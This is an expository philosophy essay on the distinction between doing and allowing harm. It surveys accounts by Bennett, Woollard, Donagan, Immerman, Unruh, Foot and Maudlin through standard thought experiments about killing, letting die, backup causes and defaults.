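Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, argues that Bennett's method can even contradict itself. Moving your head straight up and moving it straight down look equally specific, but if we also describe what the rest of the body does, there may be many more ways to end up with your head lower. Pairing each movement with a counterpart won't help, because such pairings don't show the relative sizes of infinite sets. For example, we can pair every real number with a number between 0 and 1. Bennett later argued that there are only finitely many possible movements, because a brain has finitely many neurons and each has finitely many relevant states. Woollard answers that a push or a kick takes time, and unless time comes in smallest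 units, even finitely many states allow infinitely many sequences.

Woollard's own method starts with the muscles. For each muscle *n* that the agent controls, a function fₙ(t) gives how much longer or shorter the muscle is at time *t* than it was at the start. The distance between two movements *f* and *g* is

d(f, g) = √( Σₙ ∫ (fₙ(t) − gₙ(t))² dt )

To compare two sets of movements, we cover each with "balls" of the same radius, where a ball contains every movement within that distance of its centre. One set is bigger if it needs more balls than the other at every sufficiently small radius. A finite number is always enough, because muscles can only lengthen and contract so fast. If we take every way of kicking the rock into the vehicle's path and shorten the leg's reach by the same amount in each, we get an equally large set of near misses. These are only a small part of the ways of not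 moving the rock. Woollard adds that nobody has to do this calculation to see the difference in size, just as a dog can catch a ball without doing physics.

This shows that "most ways of moving" can have a clear meaning, though it may have others. If we measured the angles of joints, or gave large muscles more weight than small ones, we might classify some close cases differently. But for boulders and rocks, the imbalance is so great that any sensible measure should give the same answer.

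We also need to know which movements are possible. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Pressing it down either way calls a nurse. Because two of his three options call the nurse, Bennett seems forced to class calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard thinks a more careful account of what makes a movement "possible" would solve this.

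### Keeping still

A better measure won't help if movements are the wrong thing to count. Warren Quinn described two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Immobility 1 and Immobility 2. In Immobility 1, if Henry keeps completely still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement by Henry will prevent this. In Immobility 2, any movement by Henry will trip a motion detector and set off the explosion, so Bill will live only if Henry keeps still.

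On Bennett's account, Henry is positively relevant to Bill's death if he keeps still in Immobility 1, because nearly every other option would have saved Bill. If he waves an arm in Immobility 2, he is only negatively relevant. Most people would say the opposite, and their moral judgments fit what they say. Quinn thinks Henry may keep still in Immobility 1 if he must do so to save five other people, but may not move in Immobility 2 to save five.

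Frances Howard-Snyder gave a less violent example in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A camper hides behind some trees while a raccoon eats the camper's food. The camper could scare it away by ringing a bell, but decides not to. If the camper were surrounded by bells, the slightest movement would scare the raccoon. The camper would still seem merely to allow the raccoon to eat, but on Bennett's account this would now count as doing.

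On this account, a person can still do harm by not moving. Bennett imagines an agent who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he stays where he is and she suffocates. It is natural to say that he killed her, and Bennett's account implies that he is positively relevant to her death.

Bennett thinks our reaction to the dust comes from habit. Keeping still is usually one of many ways to leave things as they are, so we assume it counts as allowing even in a contrived case where it is almost the only way to bring something about. He adds that if Henry had to sweat and strain to keep still, his stillness would feel much more like a doing. In Bennett's view, people have a clear distinction in mind but sometimes drift away from it, and an intuition against his account does not amount to a rival account.

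That is a fair answer to someone who has only the intuition, but people's verdicts in these cases consistently fit what would have happened without the agent. If Henry had not been in the room, the dust would have settled and the motion detector would have stayed silent. Without the camper, the raccoon would have eaten the food. Without anyone on her chest, the patient would have gone on breathing. Counting the available movements gives the usual verdict only for the patient.

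### The assassin with a backup

In Howard-Snyder's other counterexample, an assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots and kills Victor. Baxter is a backup cause, something that would have produced the same harm if the actual cause had not. Because of Baxter, most of the ways Sassan could have moved would still have led to Victor's death. Bennett's account therefore makes Sassan negatively relevant to the death, even though he killed Victor.

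Bennett replied that we should ask about the fact that Victor died at a particular time, or by that time. If Sassan had hesitated, Baxter's bullet would have arrived a little later, so Sassan may be positively relevant to the earlier death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Baxter could have a faster gun, so that his bullet would have arrived at the same moment. Asking why Victor died from this particular bullet doesn't help either, because Baxter might have a switch that fires Sassan's gun. And if we ask why Sassan was the one who killed Victor, we assume the answer that the account was supposed to give.

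In the survey of the debate, Woollard calls it a mistake to assume that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. *Most Ways I could Move* therefore splits Bennett's question in two. We first identify the fact about the agent's conduct on which the upshot depends, and then ask whether most ways of moving would have made that fact true. Woollard's example is a vehicle that someone else would have pushed off the cliff if the agent hadn't. The relevant fact is still the positive fact that the agent pushed it.

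The same method gives the right answer for Sassan, since most of the ways he could have moved don't involve pulling a trigger. But here the counting shows only that pulling a trigger is a fairly specific action, and no longer shows whether Victor was going to die anyway. Woollard relies on our intuitive ability to pick out the relevant fact, and in this case we presumably pick out the shot because the bullet that killed Victor came from Sassan's gun.

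On Chappell's account, Victor's death was the default, provided that Baxter's plan was robust. This sounds right as a description of Victor's prospects, because he was doomed with two assassins after him, but it doesn't help us decide which of them killed him.

### Why Bennett gives the line no moral weight

Bennett thought the distinction obviously has no moral significance in itself once we see what it amounts to. He argued that if someone's conduct leads to a disaster, they can't be any less to blame just because most of their alternatives would have led to the same disaster.

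Bennett then extended this conclusion to killing and letting die. Letting someone die is negative relevance plus further features, such as knowledge of the danger, that tend to make the conduct worse. Killing is positive relevance without certain complications. Someone who hires a murderer is positively relevant to the death but doesn't kill, and the same may be true of someone who kicks a rock and, through a string of coincidences, drowns an angler. Bennett denied that either complication in itself makes the conduct better. So if negative relevance is no better than positive relevance, letting die is no better than killing.

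To explain why killing still seems worse, Bennett points to differences in difficulty and knowledge. It is easier to comply with banishment from Liechtenstein than with banishment to Liechtenstein, because the first leaves you almost the whole world to live in. You can avoid opening a gate while doing almost anything else, but to close one you may have to run to it. He also describes a woman who dies in a fire because nobody phoned at midnight and woke her. Any number of people could have phoned, but none had reason to think a call would save her life.

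Bennett calls a fact like negative relevance a signpost. If your neighbours' car is in their driveway, you shouldn't open your windows while playing loud music, but the car matters only as evidence that the neighbours are at home. Negative relevance is likewise evidence that someone couldn't easily have prevented a harm, or didn't know that they could. This evidence is sometimes misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that preventing a death may only take an easy phone call for an ambulance, while it can be hard to avoid killing a child at the bottom of a well if the only alternative is to go on hanging from a rope above.

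Bennett was less confident about his measure. He found it suspicious that the measure described conduct in terms of arm swings and foot shoves and made no use of ideas such as sharing or betrayal, which give conduct its importance. He considered measuring what people could do with their money instead. Cancelling a payment to a poor village and never sending one would then both be ways of not giving, as would buying bonds or a swimming pool. He couldn't see how to apply this to other cases, and he had no more success with measures based on probability or difficulty. But he admitted that with a different measure, it might be less obvious that the distinction lacked moral weight.

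Woollard accepts Bennett's general approach but thinks the distinction does matter, and defends it indirectly in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* by appealing to our duty to take account of harm we might cause. Nobody can consider every harmful consequence of their behaviour, so we are required to respond to those with some feature that makes them easy to notice. This fits Bennett's remark that each of us is negatively relevant to millions of states of affairs.

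But most people judge Bob's two cases differently, and how easy the harm is to notice or avoid can't explain why. The danger to Victor is equally plain in both cases, and sparing him would be equally hard for Bob. Bennett would have to say that most people are wrong about one of the two.

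## The default as what would have happened without the agent

Most people judge that Henry merely allows Bill's death when he keeps still in the dusty room, and Bill would have died without him. This suggests a simple theory on which an agent does harm if the harm would not have occurred without the agent's intervention, and allows harm if it would have occurred anyway and the agent could have prevented it.

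The theory gives the right answers in Bob's two cases. Without Bob, the boulder blocking the road would stay in place and Victor would live, but the boulder already rolling would still kill Victor. These answers don't depend on how determined Bob was or what his sister expected, and reaching them doesn't require measuring the ways he could have moved. The theory also seems to explain why the distinction between doing and allowing matters. If Bob lets the boulder roll, Victor ends up exactly as he would have without Bob, so it is hard to see what Bob has taken from him.

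But "without the agent" can mean that the agent never existed, was somewhere else, or was there but unable to act.

### Taking the person away

One way to set the default is to imagine that the agent never existed. Shelly Kagan's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is about a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance and begs him for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and had enough to eat. This test therefore implies that the king killed his brother, when he clearly only let him die. Removing an agent's whole life from history changes too much, including things unrelated to the refusal.

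A smaller change is to imagine that the agent was absent at the time. If the king had been away hunting, his brother would presumably still have starved, so the king now counts as letting him die. But even a short absence can change too much. Bennett imagines a fool who starts a car rolling toward a cliff only because he sees the agent standing there. The agent could put a rock in the car's way but doesn't. Without the agent, the car would never have moved, so the theory implies that the agent destroyed the car.

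Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is harder to answer. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim to death in the same way and at the same time. The victim would have died even without Franz, so the theory implies that Franz merely allowed the death. But Franz killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not make the killing any less wrong.

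A defender could reply that we should imagine Hans away as well, in which case the victim survives and Franz counts as the killer. But we would need a reason to remove Hans when we don't remove the river in which a swimmer is drowning while a bystander looks on. The natural reason is that the river drowns the swimmer, whereas Hans does nothing to Franz's victim. This is a fact about what actually produced the death, but the theory was meant to rely only on what would have happened otherwise. Frances Kamm, who uses a default of this kind to argue that rewording a case doesn't change what the agent did, makes an exception for cases where something else would have been enough to cause the harm.

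### Taking away only the power to act

Alan Donagan proposed a subtler version in *The Theory of Morality* (1977). He leaves the agent in place but imagines them unable to act. The situation, including the agent's body and mind, then changes according to the laws of nature. Donagan calls this the course of nature and holds that an agent either intervenes in it or abstains from intervening.

Bennett illustrates the idea with three reasons why a woman's head might move. A brick might hit it, in which case her agency isn't involved. She might nod, which is an intervention. Or she might feel a sneeze coming and decide to let it happen when she could suppress it, which is an abstention.

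Bennett considered Donagan's account the best rival to his own and improved it in several ways. For example, Donagan sometimes writes as if people allow something only when they abstain from intervening in anything at all. Hardly anyone ever does that, and a man who lets a vehicle roll over a cliff may be busy making a daisy chain. Whether he allows the fall depends on whether the vehicle would still have gone over if he had abstained.

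Donagan also held that if you start a fire and I could have stopped you, I didn't allow the fire to start, because it came about through your agency. Bennett thinks it clearer to ask separately whether I intervened and whether anyone else did. On his reading, the course of nature is what would have happened if this agent had not intervened, so it can include other people's conduct, and we don't have to believe that human action stands outside nature.

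Donagan considers only the point in Bennett's square of possible movements at which the agent exercises no agency. If the harm follows at that point, the agent allows it. This avoids the problem of measuring the square. It also gives the right answer about the fool, because an agent who had lost the power to act would still have been standing there, and the fool would still have started the car.

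The two accounts usually agree. To separate them, Bennett uses cases in which a body would move by itself. In one example, an alarm will sound if Henry presses a button, which takes a fairly specific movement. Henry feels a spasm coming that would jerk his hand onto the button, and he suppresses it. On Donagan's account, Henry keeps the alarm silent, because it would have sounded if he had been unable to act. Bennett thinks that Henry has merely refrained from setting it off.

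In the reverse case, a man feels a spasm coming that will make his body shove a parked vehicle toward a cliff. He could suppress it but chooses not to. Donagan's account implies that the man merely allows the vehicle to roll, and Bennett suspects few people will be comfortable with that description.

These examples are less damaging than Franz and Hans. Someone who has to fight their own hand to keep an alarm quiet can fairly claim to have kept it quiet. Bennett concluded that he and Donagan were both right. He thinks we speak confidently of allowing only when the outcome would have followed from nearly anything the agent did and would have followed if the agent had not acted at all.

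Howard-Snyder has a more serious objection. A crash wakes a man sleeping on a hillside, and he sees a large rock rolling toward him. He could easily get out of the way, but the rock would then gain speed and kill a group of children further down. He tenses his muscles, stands his ground and stops the rock, but is badly injured. If he had stayed asleep, his body would have stopped the rock anyway, so Donagan's account seems to imply that he merely allowed it to stop.

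Imagining the man absent works better here, since the rock would then have reached the children. It also works better for Bennett's agent who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest, since she could have breathed if he had been elsewhere. On Donagan's account he merely allows her to suffocate, because he would still have been crushing her if he had been unconscious. Donagan's comparison keeps the agent's body in place, so it misses harm that an agent does through body weight alone.

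Kagan shows that we can't avoid choosing among these versions by asking what would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. Suppose I watch Maude drown. If I had reacted differently, by saving her, she would have lived, so on this test I count as having drowned her. By the same reasoning, everyone who could have prevented a harm counts as having done it, and the distinction between doing and allowing disappears.

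| What we imagine about the agent | Test case | What this implies | The usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | The king refuses to feed his brother | He kills his brother | He lets him die |
| Was absent | Franz tortures a victim while Hans is ready to step in | He lets the victim die | He kills the victim |
| Was asleep or inert | The man on the hillside stands his ground | He merely lets the rock stop | He stops the rock |
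| Had no power of action, while his body followed the laws of nature | Henry suppresses the spasm | He keeps the alarm silent | He refrains from setting it off |
| Reacted differently | Someone watches Maude drown | They drown her | They let her drown |

The outcome in each row is a matter of fact. But the facts don't determine which row to use, and we are tempted to pick the one that gives the verdict we already wanted. Howard-Snyder suggests that "the distinction between doing and allowing" may not refer to any single distinction, only to several that largely overlap. That would explain why Bob's two cases are so clear. Victor dies if the boulder was rolling and lives if it was resting on the road, whether Bob never existed, was absent or was asleep.

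### Doing nothing to someone

Daniel Immerman defends a similar default in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, but uses it to define harm. He argues that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the agent had done nothing to them.

The comparison covers only the period of the action. When a boy knocks over his sister's Lego tower, we ask how she would have fared if he had done nothing to her during that time. We also hold constant whatever doesn't depend on the action. Suppose a doctor's treatment slows a patient's decline. The illness harmed the patient, who is worse off than before the treatment, but the treatment helped, because the patient would have been even worse off if the doctor had done nothing.

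Immerman also requires the comparison to be neutral, meaning that in the imagined case the agent neither helps nor harms. In his example, a man called Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil, and would have dismembered him if he hadn't choked him. On the most popular definition of harm, which compares an action with whatever would have replaced it, the choking did Phil no harm. Immerman avoids this result by comparing the choking with a case in which Knight leaves Phil alone, which would have been better for Phil.

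Immerman's default is intended to be free of moral assumptions, because people can do harm even when they act as they ought to. A parent may be obliged to throw a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler, but the rock still harms the dog. If the default were what the parent ought to have done, throwing the rock would not depart from it. Similarly, when someone complains that a police officer harmed them, the officer's reply "I didn't do anything to him" sounds like a denial, while "I was just doing what I was supposed to" sounds like an excuse.

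It is less clear what counts as doing nothing to someone, since anyone who breathes in a shared room uses up a little of the others' oxygen. Immerman leaves open whether "nothing" means virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting. The second reading would make his definition of harm circular, so he would do better to choose the first, even though it is vague.

The account works well when the backup cause is what the agent would have done next, as with Knight, but less well when it is what someone else would have done. Immerman's companion paper, *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, describes two rival gangs that have each ordered a member to kill a politician called Paul. One member kills Paul, knowing that the other would otherwise have done so. Paul would still have died if the killer had done nothing, so the account implies that the killing didn't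 harm him.

Immerman is prepared to accept this, and points out that the most popular definition gives the same answer. He also compares the killer with someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and unknowingly into the path of another. The rescuer seems not to have harmed the pedestrian, who would have died anyway, and Immerman finds it hard to see why the gangster's case should differ.

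Immerman adds that when several people act on a victim, we can ask whether their actions were harmful as a set. One murderer drugs a witness, and a partner then stabs the witness to death. Without the drug, the stabbing would have been far more painful. Without the stabbing, the witness would have woken in agony and died of the drug. So the witness would have been no better off if only one murderer had held back, but would have lived if both had. He concedes that he hasn't settled whether each action in a harmful set is itself harmful, or how to divide the harm between them.

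This doesn't obviously help with Paul or with Franz's victim, because only one person acted in those cases. Immerman's answer is easier to accept if we distinguish the purposes a default might serve. Perhaps Paul was no worse off, since he was going to die that day whatever his killer did, but that doesn't cast doubt on who killed him.

Immerman also concedes that, on this account, if Bob adopts a dog and then ignores it, he doesn't harm the dog, because he does nothing to it. Immerman replies that neglect can be very wrong without being harm, because Bob took on an obligation to the dog. He holds only that harming is worse than failing to help when other things are equal.

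Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, raise an objection to the account that they consider fatal. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Without the song, Brian would have felt the same pain and missed some pleasure, so the singing plainly did him no harm. But the account compares Brian's situation with one in which Alexander does nothing to him. There would then have been no kick either, and Brian would have been better off, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick were soft enough and the song nice enough to leave Brian better off overall, the account would imply that the kick was harmless.

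They also consider several repairs. One is to ask how Brian would have fared if Alexander had not sung and had done nothing in its place. But Alexander might be kicking and singing only to show that he can do two things at once, in which case he would not have kicked without singing. Another is to compare doing only the action in question with doing nothing. This fails when someone injects two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but great pain separately. Each injection would count as harmful, although the person who received both felt only pleasure.

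The objection shows that we can't isolate the effect of one action by removing everything the agent did. It is less of a problem for the theory of doing and allowing, which concerns a particular harm. Brian's pain would not have occurred without Alexander, so Alexander counts as doing that harm regardless of his singing.

Johansson and Risberg are less insistent about an earlier counterexample of their own. Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. Johansson and Risberg still find it fairly persuasive that Knight harmed Phil, but they now allow that one could defensibly deny it, since Phil was already on course to be choked, independently of Knight.

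### When the agent made the threat

Immerman's account depends on when we start the comparison, as one of his own examples shows. Batman gives Robin some golf clubs, and the Joker then persuades Batman to take them back. Robin is no worse off than if Batman had never done anything, but he is worse off than if Batman had done nothing after giving him the clubs. Immerman thinks this explains why people are torn about the case. Howard-Snyder makes a similar suggestion about someone who writes a cheque that could save a life and then tears it up. We can imagine that the person was absent only when the cheque was torn up, or also when it was written.

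The choice of when the agent's absence begins matters more when the agent's past conduct was dangerous. In a case adapted from the philosopher Jason Hanna, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning. Her victim drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless she warns him. If we imagine her absent only after she has added the poison, he still dies, so she allows his death by keeping quiet. If we imagine her absent from before she added it, there is no poison and he lives.

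Ingmar Persson describes a woman who feels a spasm coming in her finger. Unless she represses it, the finger will pull the trigger of a gun and kill a man called Vic. On Donagan's account she allows the death, because the gun would have fired if she had been unable to act. But if she had been absent, so would her finger, and Vic would have lived. So we have to decide whether the default includes the agent's body, as well as when it starts.

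Philosophers describe both women as letting themselves do harm. Charlotte Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, uses two variations on the poisoning to show why letting oneself do harm is hard to classify. In one, the poisoner has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers drowning in a pond. Most people think she should warn her victim. If she were merely allowing harm, we would expect them to think she should save the two strangers.

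In the other variation, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do this. But if failing to warn the two counted as killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and it would be better to kill one. Her silence therefore seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm but easier to justify than doing it.

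Persson doubts that either judgment has a good basis. He finds it mysterious that what we do now should matter more than what we did earlier, and sees something self-indulgent in caring more about our own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. As for the spasm, he argues that it can't make a moral difference whether the twitch is inside us or outside. Woollard disagrees, arguing that our special relationship with our own bodies makes us specially responsible for what they do.

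Persson originally presented the problem as a paradox. The doctrine of doing and allowing seemed to imply both that the poisoner may keep quiet, because she would be allowing harm, and that she may not, because she would be doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that most defenders contrast doing harm with merely allowing it, so there is no contradiction. These defenders still have to say how much the morning's poisoning matters when judging her silence in the afternoon.

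Unruh answers that the poisoner allows harm but has a special obligation to her victim, because she has already wronged him by putting him in danger. The obligation is strong enough to put him ahead of strangers but not to justify killing anyone. Hanna had considered and rejected this idea. He imagines someone who will become violent while sleepwalking unless they buy an expensive drug. They should buy it even if the money could prevent much more harm elsewhere, although they haven't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we foresee wronging, which is why someone prone to drunk driving should book a cab before going out.

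Suppose instead that one of the victims had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, so that the poisoner was not at fault. Unruh thinks the poisoner should still put her own victims first, and compares her to a careful lorry driver who runs over a child and takes responsibility for it. I find this plausible, but it is easier to explain by the fact that the poisoner created the danger than by the claim that she wronged anyone.

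Either way, the default can start in the present, and the agent's past can affect what she owes. This is simpler than searching for the correct starting time, and another of Hanna's examples makes that search look hopeless. Last week, an agent created a threat to five people. Five minutes ago, she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can now press a second button that would undo the effect of the first. If she does nothing from now on, one person will die. If she had done nothing since just before she pressed the first button, five would die. If she had done nothing since before last week, nobody would die.

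Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would tell the agent to press the second button, since it is odd to forbid someone to start a deadly process and then permit them to let it continue. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that pressing the second button would endanger them again.

Unruh argues that climate change has the same structure. Suppose past emissions will increase infectious diseases unless we act now. If we start the comparison today, a country that stops emitting and does nothing else merely allows the harm. Unruh rejects the argument that present generations therefore fulfil their obligation not to harm by keeping their own emissions low. If the developed nations that caused the warming still exist as agents, they are like the poisoner rather than a passer-by.

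Much then depends on who counts as the same agent. In Unruh's example, a city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches lets itself do harm if it doesn't replace them. A campaign group that could have pressed the council to act only allows harm, if it had no part in the purchase. A government may likewise be responsible for coal plants it funded fifty years earlier, even if all its members have changed. A single household presumably can't make a perceptible difference to total emissions, so Unruh's argument applies more easily to governments and groups of countries.

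### "I had nothing to do with it"

Even a clear default would not show that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. Defenders sometimes argue that we aren't responsible for a harm that occurs when we don't exist or can't act. If we are then added to the scene and everything else stays the same, our presence makes no difference to the harm, so it might seem that we still aren't responsible.

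Bennett thinks this confuses "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" with "I had nothing to do with it". If my agency played no part in a death, it follows that I did nothing wrong. But if I stood by when I could have prevented it, the death was a consequence of how I used my agency. Howard-Snyder similarly observes that politicians' careers have depended on whether they were in the room while others planned a conspiracy.

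It also does not help to say that someone who allows harm lets nature take its course. Howard-Snyder points out that it is often better to interfere with nature, for example by restarting a heart. Defenders of the doctrine also think it wrong to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two, though neither option leaves matters to nature.

Bennett had concluded that his own distinction obviously lacks moral weight, but of Donagan's he said only that anyone who believes it has weight owes us a reason. Donagan never seems to have offered one. When he defended moral absolutism against an attack by Bennett that relied on Bennett's version of the distinction, he didn't even mention that his own was different.

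Kamm gives the best answer, which concerns the victim's claims more than the agent's innocence. She argues that someone who is merely allowed to die loses only life that they would have had with the agent's help at that time. To prevent the death, someone would have to impose on the agent. When Bob doesn't use his car as a barrier, Victor loses a life he could have kept only with Bob's help, whereas when Bob pushes the boulder, Victor loses a life he had independently of Bob. Kamm thinks we have a stronger claim against others to what we have independently of their efforts than to what we could have only through those efforts.

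On this answer, Bob could have prevented both deaths and is answerable for his choice in both. The default matters morally because comparing what happened with a world without Bob's help shows what Victor already had. Someone who thinks that people have an equal claim to whatever they need will reject this answer, so it can't prove the doctrine from neutral premises. It also doesn't excuse a parent who lets a child starve, because the child has a special claim to the parent's help, even though it loses only what it would have had with that help.

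## The default as a process already under way

Sassan killed Victor because the bullet that hit Victor came from Sassan's gun. We can tell this from what happened, without asking what Baxter would have done. This suggests looking for the default in the actual world instead of in an imagined one without the agent. On this view, the default is a real process already under way, such as a boulder rolling down a slope, and what matters is how the agent is related to it.

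### Foot's four relations

Foot suggested this in her 1967 article and developed it in later ones. She starts by observing that we think of particular events as the results of particular sequences. A harmful sequence is the chain of events that leads to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four ways Foot thinks an agent can be related to such a sequence.

| Relation | What the agent does | Example | Foot's classification |
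|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Sets the sequence going | Bob pushes a boulder that was at rest | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeps it going when it would have stopped | Bob gives a slowing boulder another push | Doing |
| Enabling | Removes something that would have stopped it | Bob kicks away a rock in the boulder's path | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Fails to stop it when he could | Bob doesn't drive his car into its path | Allowing |

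Foot at first counted only initiating as doing harm. She later added sustaining, reasoning that an agent who sustains a sequence starts a new stage of it. She counts enabling as allowing even though it takes an action, so she agrees with those who say that John lets the vehicle go over the cliff when he kicks the rock away. This is the most disputed part of her account, and Woollard later revised it so that whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm can depend on whose barrier it is.

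Foot's account can handle backup causes. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard supposes that a bulletproof shield protects Baxter, so Victor will die whatever Sassan does. Sassan still does harm if he shoots, because he starts the sequence that kills Victor. Foot's account also seems to fit cases where someone keeps still. When Henry stays motionless in the dusty room, the dust is already settling, whereas the motion detector does nothing until he waves his arm. The agent on the patient's chest doesn't move either, but his weight suffocates her, so we can say he sustains the sequence.

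Foot thinks rights against interference (negative rights) are generally stronger than rights to help (positive rights). She uses this difference to explain why interfering with an existing sequence of events is harder to justify than withholding help.

The trolley problem is a test of whether the direction of an existing sequence matters. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Turning it seems permissible, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit took such cases to show that we have no reason to leave a threat heading where it is. Kamm replied with a version in which there are five people on each track. If the trolley's direction didn't matter, turning it would be as justified as leaving it alone, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave it alone. This is hard to explain without giving some weight to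 where the trolley was already going.

### Does the process have to come first?

Quinn describes a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man lets the neighbour die, but it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger while the furnace was still burning. Samuel Rickless answers that the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold were already a threat.

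Woollard thinks the order of events is irrelevant. Suppose you know that a boulder is going to crush someone on a hillside, and you drive past without helping. You allow the death whether the boulder is already rolling, starts rolling as you pass, or starts several hours later. Woollard therefore suggests that the sequence has to be suitably independent of the agent, but doesn't have to begin before the agent's choice.

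Woollard thinks Foot herself was misled on this point. Foot argued that abortion starts a fatal sequence, because being in the womb doesn't put a fetus in danger but only makes it dependent, as children depend on their parents for food. Woollard replies that if an abortion merely withdraws life support, it doesn't matter whether the fetus was in danger beforehand.

"Independent" is hard to define here. It can't mean that the sequence would have gone the same way whatever the agent did, since the furnace went out only because nobody refuelled it. Defining an independent sequence as one that would have run its course without the agent brings back the imagined world that the account was supposed to avoid.

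### Laws of motion as a default

Physics may give us a better definition. In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that we often identify causes using two kinds of law. Inertial laws describe how a thing behaves when nothing acts on it, and laws of deviation describe what disturbs this behaviour and how. His model is Newton's laws of motion. According to the first, a body at rest stays at rest, and a moving body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, unless a force acts on it. According to the second, a force *F* gives a body of mass *m* an acceleration *a* = *F*/*m* in the direction of the force. Maudlin calls laws that divide this way quasi-Newtonian.

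He imagines a world in which forces act only between particles within an ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of each other. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only one particle, Q, has come close enough to affect it. So Q made P move. Now suppose the area is full of devices that track Q and would have launched an identical particle at P if Q had strayed. We no longer know whether P would have moved without Q, but this is no reason to doubt that Q moved it. The only counterfactual we need is that P would have stayed at rest if no force had acted on it, which follows from the first law.

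In the same way, Dennett's second meteor literally deflected the first. It exerted a force on the first meteor and changed its motion, and would have done so even if no astronomer had been watching. Each meteor had its own path and the collision made both depart from it, so we don't have to choose one path as the default. This gives a definite meaning to what Chappell called a local course. To say that the collision averted a catastrophe, we still have to extend the first meteor's old path beyond the collision point and see whether it reaches Earth.

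Some possible worlds lack laws of this kind. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell that is on has no natural tendency to stay on or to go off. The whole three-by-three block around it produces its next state, and Maudlin concludes that at this level there is no undisturbed behaviour to interrupt. A glider, however, keeps travelling across the grid until it runs into something, so it may have a default even if the cells that make it up do not.

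### Which forces belong to the path?

A meteor never moves in a straight line at constant speed, because the Sun is always pulling on it. Maudlin notes that Newton would say the Sun's gravity causes even Earth to depart from its undisturbed motion. Taken literally, the first law makes the meteor's undisturbed path a straight line, which may not lead to Earth. At Earth's distance, the Sun's gravity produces an acceleration *a* of about 0.0059 metres per second squared, which shifts a body by ½*at*² in time *t*. Over one day, the shift is about 22,000 km, more than three times Earth's radius.

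Suppose the first meteor is a day away from hitting the centre of Earth. If we leave out the Sun's pull on the meteor but keep Earth in its orbit, the meteor will usually miss. If we leave out the Sun's pull on both, the meteor hits, because the two bodies lose almost the same acceleration. Astronomers normally treat the orbit around the Sun as the undisturbed path and add smaller influences as disturbances. This choice makes the calculations easier, but the first law doesn't require it.

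Einstein's general theory of relativity suggests a less arbitrary choice of default. John Norton's *Causation as Folk Science* points out that gravity is fundamentally not a force in this theory, although we can treat it as one within the solar system. A meteor falling freely around the Sun is then already on its undisturbed path, and a collision would still disturb it. But if a heavy spacecraft flew beside an asteroid for years and drew it away from Earth by gravity alone, this default would imply that the spacecraft never disturbed the asteroid, though everyone would say that the spacecraft had deflected it.

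Much of the difficulty goes away if we ask only what the second meteor did to the first. Newtonian forces add up, so the collision changes the first meteor's velocity in the same way whether or not we count the Sun's pull as part of the undisturbed path. Either way, the second meteor deflected the first. But whether the first meteor was on course for Earth depends on which forces we include in that path.

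Maudlin himself doubts that the most basic laws of physics are quasi-Newtonian. If they aren't, we may be able to say little more about the cause of an event than that it is everything in the earlier state of the world that could have affected it. This would include Bob's push, but also much that nobody would call interference, and physics would not distinguish between the two.

### Patients, harvests and economies

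The process view could be right even if basic physics has no default. Maudlin thinks that common sense and sciences such as biology try to divide the world into things that each behave in their own way when undisturbed. We expect a computer to keep running its program until someone presses a key. We also expect a living body to stay alive, which is why coroners look for a cause of death. Maudlin points out that only constant activity inside the body keeps it alive, so it would make more sense to demand several "causes of life" for each day we survive.

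It is less clear what counts as leaving a patient alone. Someone who gets no water will die within days, even if nobody touches them. Maudlin counts a lack of something as a possible cause of death, as when people starve or suffocate, so the body's undisturbed state apparently includes a supply of food, water and air. Does it also include insulin for a diabetic who has injected it for twenty years? If a nurse withholds the insulin, the patient's blood sugar rises in the same way whatever the answer. But if the undisturbed state includes insulin, the nurse disturbs it, and if not, the diabetes is a process already under way that the nurse merely fails to stop.

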